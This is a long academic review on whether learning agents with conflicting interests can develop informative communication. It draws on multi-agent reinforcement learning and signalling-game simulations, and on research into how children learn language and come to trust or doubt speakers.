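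The new rule removed A's advantage and also gave the agents a common interest in naming the same division. An average pool can be divided in about 43 ways, so two agents that cannot talk are unlikely to name the same division by luck, although they could learn a fixed rule for choosing one. The experiment shows that self-interested agents can learn to communicate in a bargaining game, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from removing A's advantage and how much came from the new need to coordinate.

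The outcome resembles the babbling equilibrium that the argument about early conflict predicts, but it can be explained without a lying sender or a disillusioned receiver. The pair got there because A stopped informing B, rather than because B stopped listening. A's silence left B uninformed but gave it no reason for distrust, and B went on accepting.

Agents couldn't lie over the easier channel, since they could hide a number but not change it. Agents with free symbols may still have gone through a period of deception first. But A ended with the same reward whether or not lying was possible, so lies aren't needed to explain the result.

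The remedy would also be different. Changing the game so that A benefits from being understood addresses the cause. A period of full cooperation might give A and B a shared code, but A would still earn more by saying nothing once they began to compete.

In an older experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) selected robots over many generations for their success at finding food. Because they competed for food, these robots also quickly evolved to conceal its location, but they never stopped giving away some information. As the signals became less informative, hiding the remaining information brought less advantage, so selection for concealment weakened.

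### Rewarding influence over others

When self-interested agents have too little reason to talk, researchers can add a reward for communicating. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for sending messages that changed what others did. They used two games in which five agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where few are left, so picking too fast ruins the supply. In both games, each agent earns more in the short run by letting others do the cleaning or limit their picking.

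At each step, every agent sends one symbol, which the others see at the next step. The influence reward for a message m is

c = Σ D_KL[p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s)],

where the sum runs over the other agents. The term p(a | m, s) gives the probabilities of a listener's possible actions after the message in situation s. The term p(a | s) is the average of these probabilities over the messages that the sender might have sent instead. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. A message that makes no difference to anyone earns nothing.

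Ordinary agents without a channel finished with a collective reward of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest, while agents with both the channel and the influence reward reached 166 and 951. This comparison does not separate the effect of the channel from the effect of the reward. However, agents with the channel but no influence reward also did worse than agents with both for most of training, and they showed almost no sign of coordinating through their messages. In Cleanup, an earlier method that penalised unequal rewards scored higher than all of these, at 275.

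Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages should help the listener, because it learns how to act only from the apples it collects and can ignore any message that does not help it collect them. Across 100 combinations of settings and starting points, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn the most, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that the listeners were selective.

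This evidence is weaker than it looks, because settings that make an agent a better learner could increase both its reward and its response to messages. Noukhovitch and colleagues also object that a measure of influence cannot distinguish communication from manipulation. Being free to ignore messages protects a listener only partly. The judge in the previous section had that freedom too and gained nothing from the prosecutor's reports, and the freedom protects a listener only after it has learned which messages to ignore.

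The settings that worked best for Jaques and colleagues in Cleanup also removed the conflict of interest from the sender's messages, because they gave the sender's own apples no weight when training those messages. Such a sender benefits from changing what the listener does, but not from any particular change, so it gains nothing by misleading the listener. Harvest is the better test of communication under conflict because the senders' own apples did count there. Even in Harvest, the agents were not independent learners, because the training method used the other agents' policies to calculate influence.

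Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that their agents met repeatedly, which discourages lying, and they make no such claim for single encounters.

Training agents on a shared reward, as with the prosocial bargainers, can help the group without helping every agent in it. When Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a share in everyone else's reward, the group collected more apples in both games. But in every Cleanup solution with a collective reward above 20, at least one agent earned zero or less, apparently because some agents did the cleaning and never ate any apples.

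### Listeners that kept following bad advice

In *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023) found agents that actively misled their partners, whereas the sender in the bargaining game hid information. Two agents each start with four coins and choose to invest all or none of them. The game multiplies the total investment by a factor f and divides the result equally between the agents. Each invested coin returns f/2 to the agent that invested it, so an agent profits from investing only if f is above 2.

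The agents trained on four values of f at once, from 0.5 to 3.5. One agent knew f exactly. The other saw only a very noisy estimate, but could receive messages from the first.

| f | Uninformed agent invests, no messages | Uninformed agent invests, with messages | Informed agent invests, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 95% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 96% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 97% | 89% |
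| 3.5 | 80% | 97% | 90% |

With messages, the uninformed agent almost always invested, even when its partner knew that investing was a bad idea and mostly kept its own coins. By these figures, the informed agent's average payoff over the four games rose from about 7.5 coins to 8.7, while the uninformed agent's fell from about 7.5 to 6.9. The exchange therefore fails the test that both agents must benefit.

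The uninformed agent kept responding to messages, although the argument in the first section implies that a receiver in its position would learn to ignore them. Orzan and colleagues had added the signalling and listening terms from Eccles and colleagues, which gave the agent a reason to respond even when doing so lost it coins. The experiment supports the warning from Eccles and colleagues that agents trained with these terms are easier to exploit, but it gives little evidence about what a receiver would do if it learned from its payoff alone.

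Keeping a statistical model of the values of f it had seen made the uninformed agent less gullible. It invested 47% of the time at f = 0.5, instead of 95%. When the two agents were equally uncertain, messages made them more cooperative. At f = 1.5, where each agent does better by keeping its coins but both gain if both invest, messages raised investment from 20% to 54%, or from 16% to 65% with the statistical model. A later journal article, *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), reports the same contrast between equally and unequally informed agents.

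### Conflict before or after a code

In all of these experiments, the agents' interests conflicted from the beginning of training. The same was true in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), which simulates two independent learning programs playing the Crawford–Sobel game itself. The programs still converged on strategies close to the most informative equilibrium that theory allows.

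In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) introduced conflict after the agents had learned to cooperate. They first trained a team on tasks such as covering an area or finding paths through a grid. Team members shared what they saw through continuous messages, and training could pass corrections back through the channel. The researchers then replaced one member with an agent that cared only about its own reward. This agent learned to send manipulative messages and did much better than the cooperative team. The researchers had not rewarded it for harming the others, but the agents were competing for limited rewards, so the others' mistakes left more for it.

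The new agent could exploit its teammates because they already relied on messages. Their policies stayed fixed during the self-interested training, so they couldn't learn to distrust the new agent. The result therefore doesn't show whether an established code would survive if the listeners could respond to deception.

Some of the most recent work does not study how a code forms. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), the sender learns how often to commit to telling the receiver its best action, but the meaning of the advice is fixed in advance. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language models instructed to be cooperative or selfish exchange numerical signals. In single encounters, "1" and "0" made up 83% of the signals, although 39 different symbols appeared. The models seem to have started with habits about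 numbers, which agents that learn from scratch do not have.

None of these experiments compares conflict that begins before the agents share a code with conflict that begins afterwards, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so. The circular game would be convenient for this comparison. One group of pairs could train at a bias of 60° throughout, and another at zero until they shared a code and then at 60° for as long as the first group. If early conflict does lasting damage, the second group should still have lower losses at the end. The comparison should also include a game like the 70:30 one, where the damage should be greatest.

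## Can communication be informative if its meanings keep changing?

In the previous section's circular game, the agents exchanged some information even though no informative code could be stable. Recent simulations of the original Crawford–Sobel game show the same thing on a larger scale. They are the strongest evidence that conflicting interests don't have to lead to babbling, although the most striking simulations use a receiver that independent learners don't have.

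### A sender that learns and a receiver that already knows

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, the economists Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen let the state take one of 21 values (0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1) and give the sender 21 symbols. The sender learns by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of estimates of how much each choice is worth. Here the table has one entry, Q(θ, m), for each symbol m in each state θ. After sending m in state θ and receiving the reward u, the sender changes that entry and leaves the others alone:

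new Q(θ, m) = (1 − α) × old Q(θ, m) + α × u.

The learning rate α is 0.05 in the simulations, so if the old estimate is −0.090 and the reward is −0.080, the new estimate is −0.0895. The sender then chooses each symbol with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the estimate for that symbol and τ is the temperature. The temperature starts high enough for the sender to try every symbol and falls to 0.0001 during training. At 0.0001, an advantage of only 0.001 in Q makes one symbol about 22,000 times as likely as another. The sender also picks a symbol at random in one round out of a thousand throughout the simulations.

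The receiver does not learn. In every round it knows how likely the sender is to use each symbol in each state, and it picks the average of the states that could have produced the symbol it receives. Calvano and colleagues have in mind something like a rental platform that recommends prices to its hosts, who work out how the algorithm behaves faster than the algorithm changes.

### How babbling breaks down

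Suppose the bias b is 0 and the sender uses all 21 symbols equally often in every state, so the receiver always picks 0.5. Now suppose the sender happens to send m1 twice as often as before in state 0.8.

1. State 0.8 now lies behind m1 slightly more often than any other state does, so the receiver picks 0.514 when it hears m1.
2. In state 0.8, m1 now costs the sender 0.082, while any other symbol costs about 0.090. The entry for m1 rises, and the sender uses it more. The same happens in other high states.
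3. In state 0.2, m1 costs the sender 0.098 and any other symbol about 0.090, so the sender uses m1 less there. The same happens in other low states.
4. As m1 comes more and more from high states, the receiver picks a higher number for it, and the differences in steps 2 and 3 grow.

The first step depends on the receiver being able to move its action by as little as 0.014. In the 70:30 game, a regularity this slight would not have changed the receiver's best act, and the process would have stopped there.

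In this way, all 1,000 senders that started from babbling reached the informative codes mentioned earlier. Calvano and colleagues prove that, without a bias, the sender can settle only on codes in which each symbol covers a group of neighbouring states, the middle state has its own symbol, and neighbouring groups differ in size by at most one. The worst such code gives each of the three middle states its own symbol and divides the states on each side into groups of two, three and four, moving outwards. Even this code removes 98% of the loss that babbling causes, which matches the lowest score in the simulations.

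The sender occasionally picks a symbol at random, so the receiver still hears symbols that the sender has otherwise stopped using. These symbols carry no information about the state, so the receiver picks 0.5, which is exactly what the sender wants in the middle state. This is why the middle state gets its own symbol. With a bias, the same unused symbols prevent the sender from ever settling on fixed meanings.

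### Exaggeration and correction

Let b = 0.1, and suppose the pair has reached a two-message equilibrium. The sender uses one symbol for states up to 0.30, which the receiver answers with 0.15, and another for higher states, which the receiver answers with 0.675. The other 19 symbols are unused, so the receiver would answer any of them with 0.5.

In state 0.40 the sender wants 0.5, so an unused symbol suits it perfectly. In fact, it prefers an unused symbol in every state from 0.25 to 0.45. If it starts using one in those five states, the receiver notices and lowers its answer from 0.5 to 0.35. That answer now attracts the sender in states 0.15 and 0.20, where it had been getting something lower, and when it uses the symbol there too, the receiver lowers its answer again, to 0.30. In state 0.45 the sender wanted 0.55, so it moves on to another unused symbol, which still gets the answer 0.5.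 (A real Q-learner makes these changes gradually.)

Calvano and colleagues prove that something of this kind disturbs every equilibrium when random choices are rare but never stop and b is more than half the gap between neighbouring states, which is 0.025 here. In their simulations, the sender ended up using one or more fixed symbols for groups of states at the top of the range. Below these, its code kept changing in a pattern they call an escalator. In each state the sender learned to use the symbol of a higher state, and in that higher state it then switched to a symbol from higher still. Once it had stopped using the lowest state's symbol, the receiver went back to answering that symbol with 0.5, and the sender began using it again in states near the middle.

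At any given moment, the changing part of the code came close to identifying each state exactly. The receiver could therefore work out the state quite accurately, and both agents did better on average than in the best equilibrium. The simulations covered biases of 0.1 and 0.2, with 1,000 runs at each. Calvano and colleagues plot the gains without stating them as numbers, but the limits can be calculated from the game:

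| Expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver, babbling | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Receiver, best equilibrium | 0.025 | 0.058 |
| Receiver, if it knew the state | 0 | 0 |
| Sender, babbling | 0.102 | 0.132 |
| Sender, best equilibrium | 0.035 | 0.098 |
| Sender, if the receiver knew the state | 0.010 | 0.040 |

The best equilibrium removes 73% of the receiver's babbling loss (the loss when signals carry no information) when the conflict of interest b is 0.1, but only 37% when b is 0.2. A changing code therefore has more room to improve on the best equilibrium when the conflict is greater.

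Under any policy the sender might adopt, in equilibrium or not, its loss exceeds the receiver's by b², because the receiver answers each symbol with the average of the states in which it is sent, so its errors average to zero. Any change in the sender's policy therefore helps or hurts both agents equally, and exaggeration brings the sender no lasting advantage. The sender still exaggerates because it updates its table one state at a time, without accounting for how exaggerating in one state changes the receiver's answer in others.

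Lowering the temperature more slowly reduced the sender's final payoff and, by the same equation, the receiver's, although slow cooling had helped the sender find a perfect code when there was no bias.

### What the receiver was spared

The argument about early conflict depends on the receiver losing reward by listening. That never happens in these simulations, because the receiver always knows what each symbol currently indicates. The simulations show that a sender's incentive to exaggerate does not by itself destroy communication, but they do not test what happens when the receiver loses reward by listening.

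Without its existing knowledge, the receiver would have to learn from experience, and would need to hear m1 about 2,000 times to tell an average state of 0.514 from one of 0.5 with reasonable confidence. The sender uses m1 in about 5% of rounds, so this would take some 40,000 rounds. But in 9,000 rounds the sender tries a given symbol in a given state about 20 times, which is enough to replace almost two thirds of its old estimate. The average state for m1 would therefore probably have changed before the receiver had confirmed it.

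Calvano and colleagues extend their proofs to a receiver that learns, but only if it learns so much faster than the sender that the sender's behavior barely changes in the meantime. They suspect that a receiver slower than the sender would make outcomes less informative and perhaps lead to babbling.

Slowness should matter less once the agents share a code. Suppose that b = 0.1 and that the receiver always takes each symbol at its original value. The sender gets what it wants by reporting each state as 0.1 higher than it is, so it has no reason to exaggerate further. The receiver loses about 0.009 on average, less than the 0.025 it would lose in the best equilibrium. At b = 0.2 it loses 0.034, which is also less than in equilibrium. A receiver that never corrects for exaggeration does well here because it starts with a code and the sender only wants it to be slightly wrong. In the conflict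 rounds of the 70:30 game, the sender wants the opposite act, and the receiver loses much more by believing it.

### When both agents learn

Condorelli and Furlan study a case closer to the one in dispute, because their sender and receiver both learn by the same kind of rule. Each keeps a table of estimates, the sender for symbols in each state and the receiver for actions after each symbol. The game has six states, six symbols and eleven possible actions. The tables start with random numbers, so the agents begin without a code, and their interests conflict from the first round. Neither can condition its choices on what happened in earlier rounds, so a concern for reputation can't explain honest behaviour.

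Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5. Every run settled down, typically within a million rounds, and most ended at or very near an equilibrium. Above a bias of 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the pairs reached either the best equilibrium or the second best. At a bias of 0.12, the best removes 86% of the receiver's babbling loss and the second best removes 69%. Up to a bias of 0.1, the best equilibrium is to report the state exactly, but the pairs managed this only when the bias was almost zero.

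This is good evidence against the claim that early conflict stops agents from building a language. The agents learned the code and dealt with the exaggeration at the same time, without any extra reward for signalling or listening. But the conditions were favourable. The six states were equally likely, so a receiver that ignored the symbols had no safe action to choose, and the receiver could adjust its action in steps of 0.1. The agents also experimented heavily at first and cut back slowly, which gave the receiver time to learn what the symbols indicated. Condorelli and Furlan found that more experimentation brought the results closer to the best equilibrium.

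Condorelli and Furlan repeated the simulations with three and nine states, with other loss functions, and with states that were not equally likely. The agents still communicated, but in one variant, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver got a lower payoff than it would have from babbling, and the sender got a higher one. They have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the receiver had several equally good actions to choose from. The receiver kept responding to messages that left it worse off. The misled agents in the public goods game did the same, but their training included a reward for listening. This receiver learned only from its payoff, which shows that receivers do not always learn to ignore messages that lower their payoffs.

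Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled at equilibria that Calvano and colleagues prove unstable. Differences in how the agents experiment probably explain much of this discrepancy. In Condorelli and Furlan's model, experimentation eventually stops completely, so the receiver no longer gets unused symbols and keeps the last answers it learned for them. When the sender had more symbols than it needed, those answers gave it no reason to use the spare ones. In Calvano and colleagues' model, the receiver automatically answers every unused symbol with 0.5, which repeatedly leads the sender to depart from its code.

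### Whether a code has to be an equilibrium to last

Garrido-Merchán asserts that an informative protocol will not survive training, whatever the architecture, unless it is an equilibrium of the game. The biased simulations are consistent with this if a protocol is one fixed assignment of symbols to states, since no such assignment lasted. But Garrido-Merchán also treats the Crawford–Sobel bound as a hard limit on how finely agents with a given bias can communicate, and the escalator exceeds that limit. Although each version of the code is temporary, at almost any time the receiver learns more than it would in the best equilibrium.

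The claim also assumes that training ends at an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán's own monograph lists theorems showing that agents that adapt without knowing each other's payoffs are not guaranteed to reach one in every game. Equilibrium theory predicted the outcome well for Condorelli and Furlan's agents, which stopped experimenting, but poorly for a sender that kept experimenting.

Messages can carry information while strategies keep changing, even when the agents' interests are completely opposed. *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (Wagner, 2012) studied a zero-sum signalling game with free messages and payoffs like those of rock–paper–scissors. Strategies that earned more than average became more common in populations of senders and receivers. The mix of strategies never settled, but the messages continued to carry some information about the state of the world.

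A two-state version shows how this can happen. In the cooperative game described earlier, both agents received a payoff of P × L, where P measures how far the sender's messages vary with the state and L measures how far the receiver's acts vary with the messages. Now suppose that the receiver gains P × L, the sender loses the same amount, and each agent steadily adjusts its behavior to increase its own payoff. Start with P = 0.3 and L = 0. The receiver begins to listen, so L rises. The sender now loses by informing the receiver, so P falls until it is negative, which means the sender has switched to the opposite code. The receiver adapts to the new code, the sender switches back, and the cycle repeats.

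The messages are informative except when P passes through zero. But over a full cycle the receiver gains nothing, because it spends as much time acting on an outdated reading of the messages as on a correct one.

The cycle also doesn't grow. A pair of agents that starts at P = 0.3 never gets beyond 0.3, and one that starts at P = 0.01 stays within 0.01 of babbling. If both agents earned P × L, the same adjustments would make P and L increase together until the agents had a perfect code.

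## How children learn language from caregivers, and when they begin to doubt speakers

Almost all children who can hear speech or see signing learn a language within a few years, although words at first mean no more to them than symbol 7 means to an untrained receiver. According to the argument in the first section, they succeed because their caregivers cooperate with them.

Cooperative partners might only make language learning easier, or they might be necessary for it. The argument about early conflict depends on the more specific claim that cooperation has to come before deception, because a child who met deceptive speakers first would stop listening. Researchers cannot raise children among deceptive speakers to test this, so the evidence comes from experiments that change one part of an adult's behaviour for a few minutes or weeks, from communities where adults seldom talk to infants,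 and from deaf children who had no existing language they could learn.

### What caregivers supply

In the Lewis game, only the sender sees the state. When a father looks at a dog and says "dog" to his daughter, the game is easier because she can see the dog too. Psychologists call this joint attention, meaning that two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does. If a word had ten equally likely meanings, a receiver that learned only from whether its guesses were right would need five or six guesses on average, even if it never repeated a mistake. A child who can see what the speaker is looking at may need only one example.

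Joint attention makes deception difficult. When a father and daughter look at a dog together, she can see for herself that it is there. He could teach her the wrong word for it, but he would gain nothing. Children can therefore learn fairly safely from talk about visible things, whatever the speaker's motives.

The father might still mean the dog's tail or its barking, but children use a speaker's gaze to help work out what a new word means. In experiments that the psychologist Dare Baldwin published in the early 1990s, an adult named one toy while the child was busy with another. By about 19 months, children connected the new word with the toy the adult was looking at.

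Caregivers also change the way they talk to infants. Golinkoff (2015) describes infant-directed speech as higher and more variable in pitch than speech between adults, with shorter utterances and a smaller vocabulary. Men, women and even young children use it, in many cultures but not all. Infants tend to prefer it. ManyBabies, a replication project, tested 2,329 infants in 67 laboratories and in 2020 reported a modest average preference of about a third of a standard deviation.

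Infants influence this speech in turn. *Look Who's Talking NOW!* describes an experiment in which mothers watched their four-month-olds on a video display and tried to make them happy by talking to them. The infants could not hear their mothers and were reacting to a hidden experimenter, who entertained some of them when the mother used infant-directed speech and others when she used ordinary speech. Mothers used more infant-directed speech when it seemed to make their infants happy, so they were adapting to receivers who did not yet know any words.

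### Responses to babbling

Infants' first syllables carry no message, like the signals in a babbling equilibrium, but caregivers respond to them anyway. To test what these responses do, Goldstein and Schwade, in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008), asked mothers of 9.5-month-olds to speak either just after their infant babbled or at moments unrelated to the babbling. According to *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, some mothers used a long vowel and others a word that alternated consonants and vowels.

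Infants whose mothers responded with well-timed vowels began to produce more full vowels, and those whose mothers responded with well-timed words produced more syllables with a consonant and a vowel. When the responses were badly timed, infants did not take up their mothers' patterns. The infants who got well-timed responses adopted the general form of what they heard, apparently without copying the particular sounds. Laing and Bergelson (2019) object that the analysis of particular sounds may have missed some copying because it ignored which sounds infants of that age can pronounce.

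Timing matters at other ages too. *An Association Between Phonetic Complexity of Infant Vocalizations and Parent Vowel Hyperarticulation* summarises experiments in which three-month-olds made more syllable-like sounds when adults answered them, and eight-month-olds babbled more, and in more mature forms, when their mothers reacted promptly. These mothers did not need to imitate the babbling to have this effect. *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* reports that adults' responses to babbling at home are also linked to the size of infants' vocabularies, though responsive families may differ from others in many ways.

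But a partner can respond promptly without being cooperative. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* describes an experiment with more than 60 infants aged seven to eight months, who played with either an unfamiliar adult or a remote-controlled car. For some infants, the car rolled forward and made a vowel sound when they babbled, about as often as a caregiver would respond. For others, it did so on a schedule unrelated to their babbling. After ten minutes, the car or the adult stopped responding for two minutes. Infants in every group became more vocal, and those who had played with the responsive car babbled the most.

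Even younger infants learn this connection from machines. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, infants of five to six months vocalised more and more while an audiovisual display imitated them. In another experiment, infants learned within five minutes that their voices made coloured shapes appear on a tablet.

These infants learned that their signals had an effect, which a sender cannot learn from a receiver that never responds. But a child cannot learn what vowels mean from a car that responds to every babble with a vowel. To learn meanings, the child needs responses that vary with what is happening nearby, as when a parent names whatever the child is babbling at.

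### Live and recorded speakers

Young infants can tell apart speech sounds from any language. Between 6 and 12 months, they lose much of this ability for sounds their own language does not use. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether hearing a foreign language at nine months would reverse the loss.

Researchers recruited 32 American infants from English-only homes. Half attended twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks with Mandarin speakers, who read to them, showed them toys, made eye contact and used their names. The other half had similar sessions in English. Another 32 infants got recordings of the same Mandarin speakers with the same books and toys, either on television or as sound alone. Afterwards, the infants heard a repeating Mandarin syllable and had to turn their heads when it changed to a similar one. English does not have this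 contrast, and an infant who could not hear it would score about 50%.

| Sessions | Infants who finished | Average number of Mandarin syllables heard | Attention (1 to 5) | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 | 33,120 | 3.53 | 65.7% |
| Live English | 11 | none | 3.59 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin on television | 15 | about 50,000 | 2.79 | no better than live English |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 | about 50,000 | 1.48 | no better than live English |

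Five hours with live Mandarin speakers brought American infants to about the same level as infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. Infants who heard recordings instead showed no learning, even though they heard 50% more syllables. Conboy et al. (2015) report similar learning from live Spanish, measured through brain activity. In *Is speech learning ‘gated’ by the social brain?*, Kuhl draws the strong conclusion from such results that the earliest phases of language learning require social interaction.

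This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The groups were small, and differences in attention may explain at least part of the result. The television group paid much more attention than the sound-only group and learned no more, but both paid less attention than the infants with live speakers. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that infants can also learn some patterns from recordings alone when the material is simple, such as a few syllables from an artificial language. Brain measurements from a later experiment suggest that a social partner improves learning even when the speech comes from a screen.

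The experiment's main limitation for the argument about early conflict is that the live and recorded speakers were equally well-meaning. They were the same people, reading the same stories in the same friendly way. The recordings did not respond to the infant, so the experiment tests the effect of interaction but not of the speaker's motives. It also tests whether infants can distinguish sounds. They need this ability to learn words, but it does not tell them what any word means.

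### Why parents have reason to inform

An infant can neither pay for information nor punish a liar, so a parent's honesty needs another explanation. The biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch finds one in kin selection. In *The evolution of language* (2005), he argues that communication among relatives, especially between parents and offspring, played a crucial but neglected role in the evolution of language. Kin selection rests on a rule by the biologist William Hamilton, which holds that evolution favours helping a relative when

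rB > C.

Here B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely they are related, which is one half for parent and child. Telling a child which berries are poisonous takes a parent a few seconds and could save the child's life, so the condition is easily met.

Laland (2016), in *The origins of language in teaching*, proposes that language originally evolved for teaching relatives. This would help explain why early language was honest, since a parent has little to gain from a child having false beliefs about food or tools. According to *Sexual selection for syntax and Kin selection for semantics* (Zawidzki, 2006), Fitch thinks that sexual selection first produced complex, melodic vocalising without word meanings, and that kin selection later supplied the meanings.

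Other apes also have relatives but did not evolve language, so kin selection alone can't explain how language began. It is a more convincing explanation of why parents who already have a language would use it to inform their children.

Robert Trivers showed in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974) why even these interests do not fully coincide. A mother is equally related to all her children, so by Hamilton's logic she should give food to whichever child benefits more. Each child, however, should value its own benefit twice as much as a full sibling's. Suppose a second helping is worth b to a boy and c to his sister. Their mother wants him to have it if b > c, but he wants it if b > c/2. If b is 3 and c is 4, she would rather keep it for his sister and he would rather eat it. To get their way, she may tell him there is none left and he may tell her he is starving. Trivers expected offspring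 to exaggerate their needs, and parents to encourage children to be more unselfish than is good for them.

So a parent and child have mixed motives whenever b lies between c/2 and c. But their conflict is over who gets the food, and neither gains if the child misunderstands the word "food". Their conflicts also tend to involve recognisable topics, such as eating, sharing and going to bed, so the child can be wary of what its parents say about those and still rely on them for everything else.

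### The lies parents tell

Many parents admit lying to their children. In *Parenting by Lying* (2009), Heyman, Luu and Lee found that parents lied to influence their children's feelings and behaviour while teaching them that lying was wrong. In *Instrumental Lying by Parents in the US and China* (2013), Heyman, Hsu and colleagues asked 114 American and 85 Chinese parents about lies meant to make a child behave. Of the American parents, 84% said they had told such lies, as did 98% of the Chinese parents. The most common lie was a false threat to leave the child behind in a public place.

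These percentages measure how many parents lie, not how often, so a parent who has lied once counts the same as one who lies every hour. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* cites an estimate that parents address about 300 utterances an hour to an 11-month-old. At that rate, a parent who told ten lies in ten hours would be lying in one utterance out of 300. In the 70:30 game, a receiver could still gain by following even a young code as long as fewer than one round in ten was a conflict round. The two situations are too different for an exact comparison, but lies would have to be very frequent to make a parent's speech useless to a learner.

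The usual lies also work only on children who understand them. A parent has no use for the threat "I'm leaving without you" until the child knows the words. Much of the deception that children meet therefore comes after they have begun to learn language, which supports Meidinger's objection to the argument about early conflict.

### When children begin to doubt

Three-year-olds are surprisingly bad at learning to distrust a speaker who misleads them. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal, Croft and colleagues, 2010), an adult played a hiding game with three-year-olds and misled them about where a sticker was. She told some children it was in the empty location, and for others she silently marked that location with an arrow. All the children searched in the wrong place at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the other place, but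 those who heard her speak continued to believe her. Children were also more likely to be misled when they could see the speaker as well as hear her.

There were only two locations, so a child could win by choosing the one the adult did not indicate. The children with the arrow worked this out, so the others presumably could have too. Heyman, Sritanyaratana and Vanderbilt (2013) found a similar contrast in *Young Children's Trust in Overtly Misleading Advice*, five studies with 212 three- and four-year-olds. A puppet introduced as the Big Bad Wolf gave them misleading advice about which of two boxes held a sticker. Three-year-olds did not consistently reject his advice, but they did better when they thought the same misleading signal came from a machine.

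Independent learners adjust only to reward. A child following that rule should have changed its behaviour as it went on losing stickers, as children did with the arrow. Children seem to have a tendency to believe what they are told, which a few bad experiences don't remove. The added reward for listening had a similar effect on the agents in the public goods game, though it left them somewhat worse off. The tendency does a child little harm because most of what people tell it is true. So children may escape babbling partly because of how they listen, as well as because of who speaks to them.

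Children's trust in speakers has limits even before age three. In *Is a Bird an Apple?* (Brooker and Poulin-Dubois, 2013), an adult named familiar objects either correctly or incorrectly in front of 18-month-olds. The toddlers were less likely to learn a new word from an adult who had misnamed the familiar objects. This is the most direct evidence here that unreliable speech interferes with word learning, although the toddlers could notice the errors only because they already knew some words.

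In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (2005), Koenig and Harris showed children two speakers, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. The speakers then gave different names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds asked the accurate speaker for information and accepted her answer, but three-year-olds did not reliably do so. When one speaker named the familiar objects correctly and the other said she didn't know their names, both age groups preferred the one who knew. Younger children may find it easier to recognise ignorance than to keep track of mistakes.

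A liar may know the truth and say something else, so recognising one takes more than noticing errors. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) separated several parts of this ability in *The Moral, Epistemic, and Mindreading Components of Children's Vigilance Towards Deception*. Three-year-olds already preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one. Children did not understand that what a known liar said was false until they were about four. At around the same age, they began to see through a speaker who they knew meant to deceive them, and they kept getting better at this over the next two years.

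In a later review, *The Role of Epistemic and Social Characteristics in Children's Selective Trust*, Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) combined studies of three- to six-year-olds, and their results fit this gradual development. Children considered both what a speaker seemed to know and social qualities such as kindness, and they gave more weight to knowledge as they grew older.

By age four, most children have long been speaking in sentences. The argument is right that they learn the language first and become skilled at detecting lies later. But they begin to prefer reliable speakers while they are still learning their first words, and this preference does not stop them from learning.

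### Speech that nobody addresses to the child

Most of these experiments took place in societies where adults talk to infants a lot. In *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (2020), Casillas, Brown and Levinson analysed day-long recordings of ten children, aged up to about three, in southern Mexico. People spoke directly to the children for less than four minutes an hour on average, yet the children began to babble, say words and combine them at roughly the usual ages.

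In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019) reported even less speech directed to children among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia. From brief observations spread through the day, they estimated that children under four received less than a minute of one-to-one talk per daylight hour.

These children show that language learning doesn't require the constant conversation familiar from American laboratories, but not that it can happen without any cooperative talk. At 3.6 minutes an hour for twelve hours a day, a Tseltal child would hear more than 250 hours of speech addressed to them each year, while the infants who learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds had only five hours in total. Casillas and colleagues also relied on coarse milestones, which could hide differences in vocabulary.

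Children seem to learn especially well from speech addressed to them. In *Talking to Children Matters* (2013), Weisleder and Fernald recorded 29 infants at 19 months, all from Spanish-speaking families in the United States. Infants who heard more speech addressed to them had larger vocabularies at 24 months, but infants who overheard more speech did not. A much larger study by Bergelson and colleagues, *Everyday Language Input and Production in 1,001 Children from Six Continents* (2023), found that children who heard more adult talk also produced more speech. That study did not separate talk addressed to the child from talk the child overheard, and talkative children may also encourage adults to talk more.

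Children can learn from overheard speech under suitable conditions. Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan (2001), in *Learning Words Through Overhearing*, found that two-year-olds could learn an object's name from a conversation between other people. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, use a simple simulation to work out how an observer might learn this way without seeing what the speakers are talking about.

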